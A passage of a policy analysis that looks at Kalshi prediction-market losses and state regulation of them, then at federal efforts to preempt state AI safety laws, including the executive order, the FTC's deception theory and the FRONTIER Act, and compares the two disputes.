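*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) is the most detailed study of Kalshi's prices. It covers trades in 46,282 contracts from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025, excluding contracts with less than $1,000 in trading and markets open for under a day. The data include the last price before each contract closed and, where possible, the price at 24-hour intervals over the previous ten days. The study compares 313,972 prices, counting both the "Yes" and "No" sides, with the contracts' outcomes.

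Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias, a pattern long familiar in racetrack betting.

The average contract lost about 20 percent before fees, but that average counts every contract equally, whatever its price, so it overstates the loss per dollar invested. Suppose a "Yes" contract costs 5 cents and wins 3 percent of the time. Its buyer loses 2 cents on average, or 40 percent of the price. The "No" buyer pays 95 cents and gains the same 2 cents, a return of about 2 percent. The two returns average to a loss of 19 percent, although the two buyers together lost nothing.

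The study also separates makers, who post offers, from takers, who accept them. Takers lost 31 percent on the average contract after fees, and makers lost 10 percent. Takers bought most of the cheapest contracts and got worse prices because they wanted to trade at once. The bias seemed weaker in 2025 than in 2024, but the sample ends before Kalshi introduced parlays and includes only a few months of sports.

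Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, reached a compatible result from 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Traders bought too many "Yes" contracts in markets that mostly ended in "No". Professional market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, earned enough from this overbuying to cover their losses to better-informed traders.

Fees may account for little of a customer's loss. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. If Teams A and B are evenly matched, $10 buys 20 contracts on Team A at 50 cents each, and the fee is 35 cents. The customer pays $10.35 for an expected payout of $10, an expected loss of 3.4 percent. A sportsbook that makes customers risk $11 to win $10 on either team, as is common, keeps an average of 4.5 percent of the amount bet.

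Now suppose the customer spends the $10 on 200 long-shot contracts at 5 cents each, which win 3 percent of the time. The expected payout is $6, so on average the customer loses $4 on the price and 67 cents on the fee, or 44 percent of the $10.67 spent.

Customers may also lose money to the gap between buying and selling prices. In one inflation market that Bürgi and colleagues describe, the best offers were 32 cents for "Yes" and 72 cents for "No". Buying both would cost $1.04 for a guaranteed payout of $1. With a gap that wide, trading on an exchange may be no cheaper than betting with a sportsbook.

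Retail customers risked around $800 million on Kalshi parlays in the first four months of 2026 and lost $117 million, or about 15 cents per dollar, according to Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data*. Sportsbooks often keep more than 18 cents. Gambling Insider objects that a similar estimate, which puts takers' overall losses at 8.4 cents per dollar over 14 days, combines two groups. As on360.ca explains, some takers buy parlays for fun, while others are sophisticated traders who bet against parlays and tend to win, so their gains hide part of the first group's losses.

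The New York City inquiry has the best data on losses by age, because Kalshi supplied it. Individual customers in the city lost $52.5 million between January 1 and November 1, 2026, an average of $108 for each of about 484,000 accounts. The 51,000 customers aged 18 to 20 lost $8.9 million, or about $175 each, compared with about $101 for older customers. Many accounts may be inactive, so people who trade regularly have probably lost much more than these averages.

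Institutions in the city gained about $340 million over the year, according to a social media post by Brad Allen that Gouker reproduces. Most of that must have come from traders outside New York, since individuals there lost far less than that. In August, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, had said that New Yorkers won $200 million on the exchange, which appears to be true only if the figure includes trading firms.

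### Debt and problem gambling

The strongest research on household finances concerns ordinary sportsbooks. States legalized them at different times after *Murphy*, so economists could compare states that had legalized betting with states that had not. Baker and colleagues' *Gambling Away Stability* (2024) used household transaction records and found that online betting reduced saving and investment. Households already short of money also took on more credit-card debt and overdrew their accounts more often. Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio's *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2024) linked online betting to lower credit scores, more bankruptcies and more debts in collection.

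These results probably apply best to states such as Texas, where event contracts gave residents their first legal way to bet on games by phone. In New Jersey, some of Kalshi's customers would otherwise have used a licensed sportsbook, and switching may have barely changed their losses. The bettors in the studies also had state safeguards and were mostly over 21, so the effect on younger customers with fewer protections could be worse.

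The same reasoning applies to New York City, where older customers could already bet on sports legally. Their $43.6 million in losses therefore can't all be an effect of federal jurisdiction. The $8.9 million lost by 18- to 20-year-olds is a better measure of that effect, though it includes losses on contracts about other subjects, and some of these customers might have used illegal bookmakers instead.

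There is less direct evidence of addiction among event-contract customers. Connecticut's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, concluded in a report that the platforms had led to gambling addiction, according to *As prediction markets grow, CT comptroller warns of 'dark side'* (Lockhart, 2026). A Florida gambling helpline has also heard from prediction-market users under 21. These calls show that some users are in trouble, but not how many, or whether they would have gambled elsewhere.

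### Forecasts, hedges and competition

The CFTC's case for event contracts rests largely on the information in their prices, and there is good evidence that the prices are informative. Bürgi and colleagues found that events happened about as often as Kalshi's prices implied, apart from the bias at the extremes, and that the prices became more accurate each day as a market neared its close. Kalshi's prices also implied a high chance that Donald Trump would win in 2024, when most polls showed a close race, though one election is weak evidence of accuracy.

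Economic forecasts may be the most valuable benefit of event contracts. The CFTC cites a Federal Reserve discussion paper by Diercks, Katz and Wright, which suggests that event-contract prices may represent the range of possible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives. A central bank or an employer could use these forecasts without trading.

The sports boom probably contributed little to this benefit. Bürgi and colleagues found that heavily traded contracts were not clearly more accurate than moderately traded ones, and the Iowa election market outperformed the polls in 1988 even though its stakes were small. Sports revenue may still help pay for economic markets that could not support an exchange on their own, but a state ban on sports contracts would not directly stop anyone from trading on inflation.

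There is less evidence of hedging. In April 2026 an environmental hedge fund, Fathom Energy, made one of Kalshi's first large customized trades, on the result of California's carbon permit auction. The broker, Greenlight Commodities, later arranged others worth up to $7 million. One of its directors told Chernikova that every trade so far had been a real hedge. But Greenlight had only about five active clients. It generally did not know their other positions, so it could not say how much the contracts had saved them.

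Total institutional trading grew from $623 million in April to $26.3 billion in October. The economist Eric Zitzewitz divides the institutions into three groups: firms that make markets, firms that take the other side of parlays, and firms that exploit small traders' mistakes, such as overpaying for long shots. None of these firms is hedging a business risk. They make it easier for others to trade, as speculators do in wheat, but some of their profit comes from retail customers' losses.

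Kalshi has begun selling "Kalshi Cover" contracts on weather and concerts, which are closer to a consumer hedge and work somewhat like insurance (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer 'Insurance' Business With Kalshi Cover*). If they are swaps, the 2010 ban on treating swaps as insurance would also prevent state insurance regulators from overseeing them.

Customers benefit more clearly from trading against one another. A sportsbook can limit or ban people who win too often, as the bucket shops did with Jesse Livermore. *Kalshi's Favorite Lie* explains that market makers on an exchange can't ban a customer who accepts a badly priced offer. The exchange collects its fee whoever wins, but the fee falls mainly on takers, who are often the less experienced side of the trade.

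Sportsbooks certainly face more competition. Fortune (2026) reported in February that shares in DraftKings and FanDuel's owner had fallen as evidence grew that bets were moving to prediction markets. It is less certain that customers now get better prices. Gouker and Ramsey (2026) argue in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing* that most bettors care more about marketing, bonuses and ease of use than about prices. They point out that DraftKings and FanDuel came to dominate American betting without usually offering the best odds.

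### What the states did

States passed their own laws while the courts still disagreed. In March 2026 Utah widened its definition of gambling to include bets on individual events. In May Minnesota made it a felony, effective August 1, to operate or advertise a prediction market, and the CFTC immediately sued. *Bans, Fees, and Felonies* (Le Riche, Randall and Perne, 2026) surveys these laws and several milder ones.

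North Carolina's budget lets federally registered exchanges operate without a state license and, starting in 2027, taxes the fees they collect from residents at 6 percent. Licensed sportsbooks pay 23 percent. Kentucky taxes transaction fees at 14.25 percent. Illinois requires a sports-betting license and charges 1.75 percent per wager, rising to 3.5 percent after the first five million wagers in a year.

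The rates are hard to compare because they apply to different things. On the $10 bet on Team A, with Kalshi's old fee of 35 cents, North Carolina would collect about 2 cents and Kentucky 5 cents. If Illinois's tax applies to the amount staked, the state would collect 17.5 cents at the lower rate and all 35 cents at the higher one. An exchange paying the higher rate would have to raise its fees or give up its revenue from the bet. New York's 51 percent tax would take about 23 cents of the 45 cents a sportsbook expects to earn on the same stake.

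New York collected over $1 billion from its tax on online gambling in 2025, so it could lose much revenue if bettors moved to untaxed exchanges. Texas has no such revenue. After New Jersey lost in the Third Circuit, its legislators removed licensing and responsible-gambling rules from a bill on prediction markets but kept a 9 percent surtax. The bill was awaiting a final vote in July.

Other laws and bills addressed cheating. A Polymarket trader bet $32,000 on the downfall of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, hours before President Trump announced his capture, and made more than $400,000, according to CBS News' *Wall Street or Vegas?*. A California bill would make it a misdemeanor for public officials to trade on confidential information, and an Ohio bill would bar them from having accounts. Tennessee made it a felony, punishable by one to six years in prison, for a party to an event contract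 to manipulate the market. Unlike a ban, such a law doesn't require an exchange to change its products.

The uncertainty hurt companies mainly through litigation and lost markets. Dozens of cases were pending by August 2026, and the CFTC had ordered Kalshi not to comply with state court orders that the agency considered an intrusion on its authority. *Can Prediction Markets Thread The Needle On State Taxation And Regulation?* (Gouker, 2026) reports that Kalshi was nevertheless pausing in Utah by late November. Utah then moved to dismiss its criminal charges. Customers in Utah lost access to contracts that people in New Jersey could still buy.

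In New York, the attorney general sued Kalshi in July for running an unlicensed gambling business. In early December a state judge, Melissa Anne Crane, ordered the company to stop offering sports contracts to New Yorkers under 21 while the case continues. She refused to impose the wider limits the state wanted, partly because she doubted how far her order could reach a national business. Kalshi's general counsel, Yaakov Roth, replied that federal law lets anyone over 18 trade derivatives, but that the company would accept "reasonable" interim measures (Hughes, 2026, *Judge orders Kalshi to stop allowing under-21 New Yorkers from sports bets*).

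The industry had argued for two years that fifty sets of state rules would be unworkable. By November, after its defeats in court, it supported a New York bill to regulate and tax prediction markets. An earlier New York bill would require exchanges to let customers exclude themselves and set limits, much as sportsbooks already do.

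## How Washington has tried to displace state AI laws

Kalshi could rely on a federal license and a federal statute, the CEA. An AI company that objects to a state law has neither, because as of December 6, 2026, Congress has not passed a general law on AI. Opponents of state AI laws have therefore asked Congress for a new statute, and in the meantime the Trump administration has looked for existing federal powers it might use instead.

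### The state laws

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, about 12 percent, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Most of the federal effort has targeted a handful of laws.

California's SB 53, from September 2025, applies to frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois legislators passed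 a third such law, SB 315, in 2026.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, instead targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using AI. It required developers and users of certain AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect consumers from it. A bank that used software to screen loan applicants would have owed this duty, as would the company that built the software. Both would also have had to keep extensive records. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the Act with SB 26-189, which relies mainly on notices to consumers.

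Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. CCIA had opposed the bill at a committee hearing in March and in May asked him to veto it, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment".

Supporters of preemption argue mainly that state AI laws are costly. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that displacing them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much he assumes state laws slow adoption. It also lumps together state laws that differ greatly in cost. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared state bills on frontier AI through June 2026 and found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that resembled the industry's own practices had become law.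 A company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when California requires one. Colorado's 2024 Act would have cost companies more, and even Jared Polis, the governor who signed it, came to criticize it.

### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Congress can displace state law without writing federal rules to replace it, and this provision would have left AI mostly unregulated for a decade. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

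By then the provision had become a condition on federal money. The government was already distributing $42.45 billion to 56 states and territories to extend broadband internet, under a program called BEAD. The final drafts offered another $500 million, and a state that took a share would have put its existing broadband money at risk if it regulated AI. Divided equally among the states and territories, the new money would have come to about $9 million each. A state that refused the offer could have kept both its AI laws and its existing money.

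A direct ban would have raised a constitutional question because, under *Murphy*, Congress may not order state legislatures to stop passing laws. A moratorium without accompanying federal rules looks much like such an order. Its defenders could have answered that it gave AI companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. In *Murphy*, the Supreme Court approved that reasoning for the federal statute that stopped states from regulating airline fares.

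Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium but argues that pressure to centralize authority persists. The vote did not bind anyone, and within six months President Trump was trying to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress.

### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot preempt state law by itself. This one directed officials to take steps that might weaken state laws or make them easier to preempt later. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a section-by-section analysis for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), Bullock (2025) points out that the order did not claim to preempt anything.

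Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and told agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to consider whether federal law already displaced some state rules. White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress.

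A leaked draft of the order had criticized both Colorado's Act and SB 53, but the final version named only Colorado's. Bullock thought this made an attack on SB 53 "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain". The final order also exempts child-safety laws, but only from the bill that the advisers were to draft, so the task force could still sue over such a law.

The FCC had the weakest legal basis for acting. Trump asked it to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A federal regulation can displace state law, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption but called the attempt to stretch the FCC's statute this far "a Quixotic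 exercise in futility".

### Suing under the dormant Commerce Clause

One of the two grounds the order suggested for the task force's lawsuits was that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws, but there were few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Bullock also noted that a company facing a costly state law could sue without the Justice Department's help, and that he knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws. He took this as a sign that the task force would have little basis for lawsuits.

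The other ground was the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not interfere too heavily with that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. Unlike a preemption claim, this claim does not require a federal statute that displaces the state law.

Courts usually strike down state laws that deliberately favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. A New York law that required safety reports only from AI developers based in other states would very probably be struck down. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act distinguishes between local and out-of-state developers, and many of the companies that SB 53 burdens most have their headquarters in California.

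Challengers therefore rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), which allows some claims against laws that treat everyone alike. Arizona had required growers to pack their cantaloupes inside the state to improve the reputation of Arizona fruit. The Supreme Court held that a court may strike down such a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws like the RAISE Act fail this test because they are unlikely to make anyone much safer.

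Bullock expects most of these claims to fail, for two reasons. First, the Court noted in *Pike* that it was not dealing with a safety law, an area where states have traditionally had more freedom. Second, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court refused to strike down a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork that Californians ate. Justice Gorsuch wrote that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". A judge who accepted Andreessen Horowitz's argument would have to decide that New York's legislature was wrong about the value of its own safety law.

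Bullock's reading of *Ross* is slightly too favorable to the states. Six of the nine justices said that courts could still weigh burdens against benefits, so a company that proved very high costs and almost no benefit would have a chance. That would be hard to prove against SB 53 because, by Bullock's account, every frontier developer already writes and publishes the safety plans it requires. Colorado's 2024 Act was more vulnerable on cost because it imposed many record-keeping duties, though Bullock expected it to survive a Commerce Clause challenge too.

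### The broadband money

Bullock thought the threat to withhold federal grants was the part of the order most likely to influence states. The order directed the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the BEAD money they had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Estimates put that money at more than $21 billion, an average of about $375 million per state and territory. Unlike the Senate's proposal, the order put this money at risk whether or not a state had accepted new funding.

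States would argue in court that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not let officials withhold it for unrelated reasons. The order tries to connect the funding to AI laws by claiming that conflicting laws could undermine the broadband networks. Bullock found this implausible, since a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans does not stop anyone from laying cable.

In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island accepted similar arguments against the Transportation Department, which had required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. The judge held that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions. But states would have more difficulty with BEAD. Congress exempted decisions about the program from the usual rules on agency procedure, and in suits under the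 BEAD statute, courts may overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that limit by arguing that officials acted outside the statute altogether, but courts seldom accept this argument.

Even a state that won in court could also lose years of funding while it waited for a ruling. Bullock cites Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the Senate debate that small conservative states with many rural residents need broadband money, while California and New York can afford to go without it. If they are right, the threat would work best on states the administration had less reason to target.

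The order also required every agency to review its other discretionary grants. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. How much an agency could withhold depends on the wording of each program, so no single lawsuit would settle the question.

New York and Connecticut adopted AI laws after the order. Colorado weakened its law, but its governor had wanted to do so before Trump threatened any grants.

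### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's 2024 Act was the only state law the order singled out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department each sued over it. The legislature had already postponed the Act, which was then due to take effect at the end of June 2026.

On May 14, before any court had ruled on either suit, Polis signed the replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the new law as based on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

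The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case, but its lawsuit may not have been the reason. Polis, a Democrat, had disliked the 2024 Act enough to support broad federal preemption of state AI laws, which mostly Republicans supported. Other Colorado politicians had also criticized the Act. The suits may have hurried the legislature or strengthened the Act's opponents, but they did not produce a decision that xAI or the Justice Department could use against another state.

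### The FTC's theory of deception

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the administration also wanted to preserve some state authority, so the proposal was narrower than a complete ban. As a recommendation to Congress, the framework had no legal effect of its own.

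The FTC is relying on an existing statute, the FTC Act, which prohibits businesses from deceiving customers. The executive order accused Colorado of forcing AI models to "produce false results" to avoid treating groups differently. On July 1 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek public comments on a policy statement based on this idea. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under the proposal, federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's by implication wherever the two conflict.

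Suppose a bank's software predicts that applicants from one neighborhood, most of whom belong to a single ethnic group, will repay their loans less often. The bank adjusts the software because it fears liability under a law like Colorado's. On the FTC's theory, the adjustment makes the predictions less accurate, so the state has required the bank to deceive people. The bank then cannot obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception, which is an argument for conflict preemption.

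Bullock, writing when the order first proposed the idea, found several gaps in the argument. Colorado prohibited only discrimination that was already "unlawful", so if the bank had to change its software, some other valid law probably required the change anyway. An inaccurate prediction is also not necessarily deceptive, because the FTC's own precedents require a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. The bank could avoid misleading consumers by explaining how its software works, and Colorado's Act required extensive disclosure. As far as Bullock could find, the FTC had never used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

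A policy statement explains how an agency intends to apply the law and does not bind the courts. A company could quote it in a lawsuit, but a judge would decide independently what the FTC Act means. EPIC objected more broadly in its July 31 comments that "the FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." The vote also came late, nearly seven weeks after Colorado had replaced its Act, and the policy statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

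### The June draft: three years without state rules on development

Only Congress could settle the matter directly. In March 2026, Senate Republicans proposed a national framework that would preempt state laws, Biometric Update reports. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it combined preemption with federal rules for frontier developers.

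The preemption clause covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model and would have expired after three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states could still have regulated how people used and deployed AI. For example, a state could have set rules for when a hospital must have a doctor check an AI system's diagnosis, but not for how the developer trained or tested the system.

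This distinction is hard to apply. Colorado's 2024 Act regulated developers and users together, so the clause might have removed half of it. A state law can also affect development without mentioning it. If a state makes hospitals use only systems that have passed a certain test, developers will train their systems to pass it.

Readers of the draft disagreed about its effect on the frontier laws. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the clause could preempt the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that those laws would survive, but quoted a critic who said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The law firm's reading fits the wording better, since a duty to plan for a model's catastrophic risks is a rule about developing the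 model.

The draft would have replaced much of the state law it preempted with federal rules. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft borrowed many provisions from the state frontier laws but changed the penalties, the definition of a safety incident and the size of company covered. LawAI called it the best federal framework for frontier AI introduced so far, but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

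### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office said the bill would give the largest developers "a single, clear national standard".

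The bill would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to let a federally licensed organization continually check whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. If a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to suspend it.

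Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: outside audits, incident reports, and disclosures about catastrophic risk. It would not have affected Colorado's 2024 Act, because discrimination is not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. California's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive too, since the clause covers reports by a developer and not by its staff. Those protections would matter more under this bill, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for giving employees no way to report violations.

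Four savings clauses protect other state laws. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so antifraud law and ordinary negligence suits against developers would survive. They could regulate the businesses and people who use AI, as long as they did not impose duties on developers over how to build, test or release a model. They could protect minors from harms that arise from using AI. And they could decide how their own governments buy and use it.

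The narrower clause won over some critics. The advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after the change, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the text still has several problems.

One is the word "new", which the bill does not define. It could mean duties that a state adopts after the bill becomes law, so SB 53 would survive because California passed it in 2025. It could also mean duties beyond the federal ones, so a state could keep a rule that copied the federal rule exactly. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the clause as "aimed at" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A judge who starts with the text might not give the summary much weight.

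The preemption also covers more developers than the federal duties do. Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whatever its size. A company that trained a model with half the bill's threshold of computing power would owe no federal duties, yet a state could not make it disclose how it manages catastrophic risks. A company above the computing threshold that had spent only $600 million would have to report on its models but would not need a safety plan, and no state could require one. The clause's operative words refer to any "AI model", though a court might read it more narrowly because the headings in section 9 refer to "frontier AI".

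This gap could widen over time. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but does not let it lower them. Each increase would release some developers from federal duties without returning any power to the states. Developers may also learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, and the department could not lower the threshold to cover them.

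The bill's timing would create another gap because Section 9 sets no delay for preemption. States would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year to publish a safety plan. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, a supporter asked Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready".

The bill also displaces some state law outside section 9. The licensed organizations that check the largest developers would be immune from suits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be a federal claim for death or serious injury, which would require proof of willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If an organization carelessly approved a model that later contributed to a disaster, the victims' families could not sue it for negligence in state court, though they could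 still sue the developer.

In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive safety reports and could, in some cases, sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. They would normally have to notify the U.S. attorney general before suing. If the federal government then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

### From ceiling to floor

Trahan changed her position after the November elections. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated bill, Targeted News Service reports. The summary replaces section 9(b) with what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the promised full text by the end of November.

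The three versions would treat the same state rules very differently. The last column is provisional because it depends on wording Trahan has not published.

| State rule | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish a plan for catastrophic risks | Probably barred for three years | Barred, if "new" means more than federal law requires | Survives if more protective |
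| Developers must take care to prevent discrimination | Probably barred for three years | Survives | Probably survives |
| Employers must tell applicants that AI screens them | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |
| Businesses may not deceive customers | Survives | Survives | Probably survives |

A federal floor would avoid the gaps in the July bill, since a state could still regulate a developer that federal law did not cover. But someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective". Suppose federal law required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state allowed 15 days but covered many more kinds of incident. A court could compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and might reach a different answer each way.

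A floor would also give technology companies much less of what they want, because they could still face stricter rules in California than in Texas, on top of a federal law with audits and penalties. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill, which still included a ceiling.

Senators have been working on a different bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws, make AI companies responsible for taking care to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Companies would get uniform rules, but the federal government would have more control over which models they could release.

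### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Trahan would then be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, so the House would be more likely to start from her floor than from his ceiling.

Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, so a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 has very little chance. But they cannot pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In March, Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would remove state rules, whereas a federal floor would add federal rules and keep stricter state ones. Democrats might accept some preemption in exchange for audits or whistleblower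 protections. If the two sides fail to agree, the state laws will remain in force.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections, although the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The executive order does not depend on Congress, so the Justice Department can keep suing states and agencies can keep looking for grants to withhold. Democratic-led committees will be able to question the officials responsible and try to block the funding conditions through spending bills, but Trump would have to sign those bills.

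## What the futures record implies for AI preemption

Congress has changed the balance between federal and state power over futures several times since 1936, so there is some evidence of what followed each change. AI preemption has no such history yet. The closest published comparison of the two disputes is one sentence in Harper's (2026) *Can the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Sue States for Attacking Prediction Markets?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute. Harper suggests that states are better at regulating values such as privacy, while the federal government may be better at regulating markets and technologies such as AI. This distinction is hard to apply because a rule against discriminatory lending software, for example, both expresses a value and regulates a technology.

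No one seems to have compared the two disputes in detail, so the lessons for AI are inferences from the history of futures regulation. Most of the people quoted on one dispute have not taken a position on the other.

### The case for one national rule

A company usually trains an AI model once and offers it everywhere. If California required a certain safety test during training, people in Ohio would use a model shaped by a legislature they did not elect. The White House's March framework similarly calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", Biometric Update reports. This argument is stronger for AI than for event contracts, because Kalshi can block customers in Nevada and keep serving the rest of the country, but a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state.

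The federal government also has more money and expertise than any state. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, makes a good case for this argument, though he opposes the June draft as written. Illinois's new law requires outside audits of frontier developers, but the developers pay the auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. The law also gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a plan that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. A federal agency with the power to write rules could set a minimum standard for both audits and safety plans.

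Supporters of a national rule also say that it gives companies legal certainty. Former senators Saxby Chambliss and Max Baucus, who worked on the Dodd-Frank Act, warned in DC Journal that if Kalshi lost to New Jersey, states could prohibit any derivative they disliked and throw a $730 trillion market into chaos. The Ninth Circuit's ruling shows that a court can prevent this while still letting a state act, because it allowed Nevada to act against sports contracts but kept states from regulating genuine swaps on licensed exchanges. The Sixth Circuit's broader ruling makes the senators' warning more plausible.

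For AI developers, however, some of the worst uncertainty has come from Washington. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced it to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a "de facto licensing regime" that relied on powers not designed for AI. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan is a small burden by comparison.

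The FRONTIER Act would limit such improvisation. Under section 8 of the U.S. House bill, federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only by following the Act's procedure. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding. Developers would gain this certainty about federal restrictions even if the bill left every state law in place.

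Chambliss and Baucus also credit the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction with allowing futures markets to flourish. This claim is only partly convincing, because the value of trading had doubled in one year before Congress created the agency. The AI industry has likewise grown without preemption, so supporters of preemption need to show that state laws are slowing the industry now.

The CFTC and Kalshi are the main advocates of a single federal authority over event contracts. Chan-Wei (2026) supports them in *Prediction Markets Should Not Be Subject to Fragmented Regulation*, written for the Cato Institute, and welcomes a federal judge's preliminary ruling that federal law probably overrides Illinois's demand for a state license. For AI, the advocates include the White House, Representative Obernolte and the trade group CCIA. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing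 Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that technology companies and venture capitalists praised the March framework.

A column in Cablefax connects prediction markets to broader technology regulation. It argues that fifty state regulators should not divide up the market and cites state privacy laws as a warning. It claims those laws burdened commerce and "delivered little in return", but gives no figures.

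### The case for state authority

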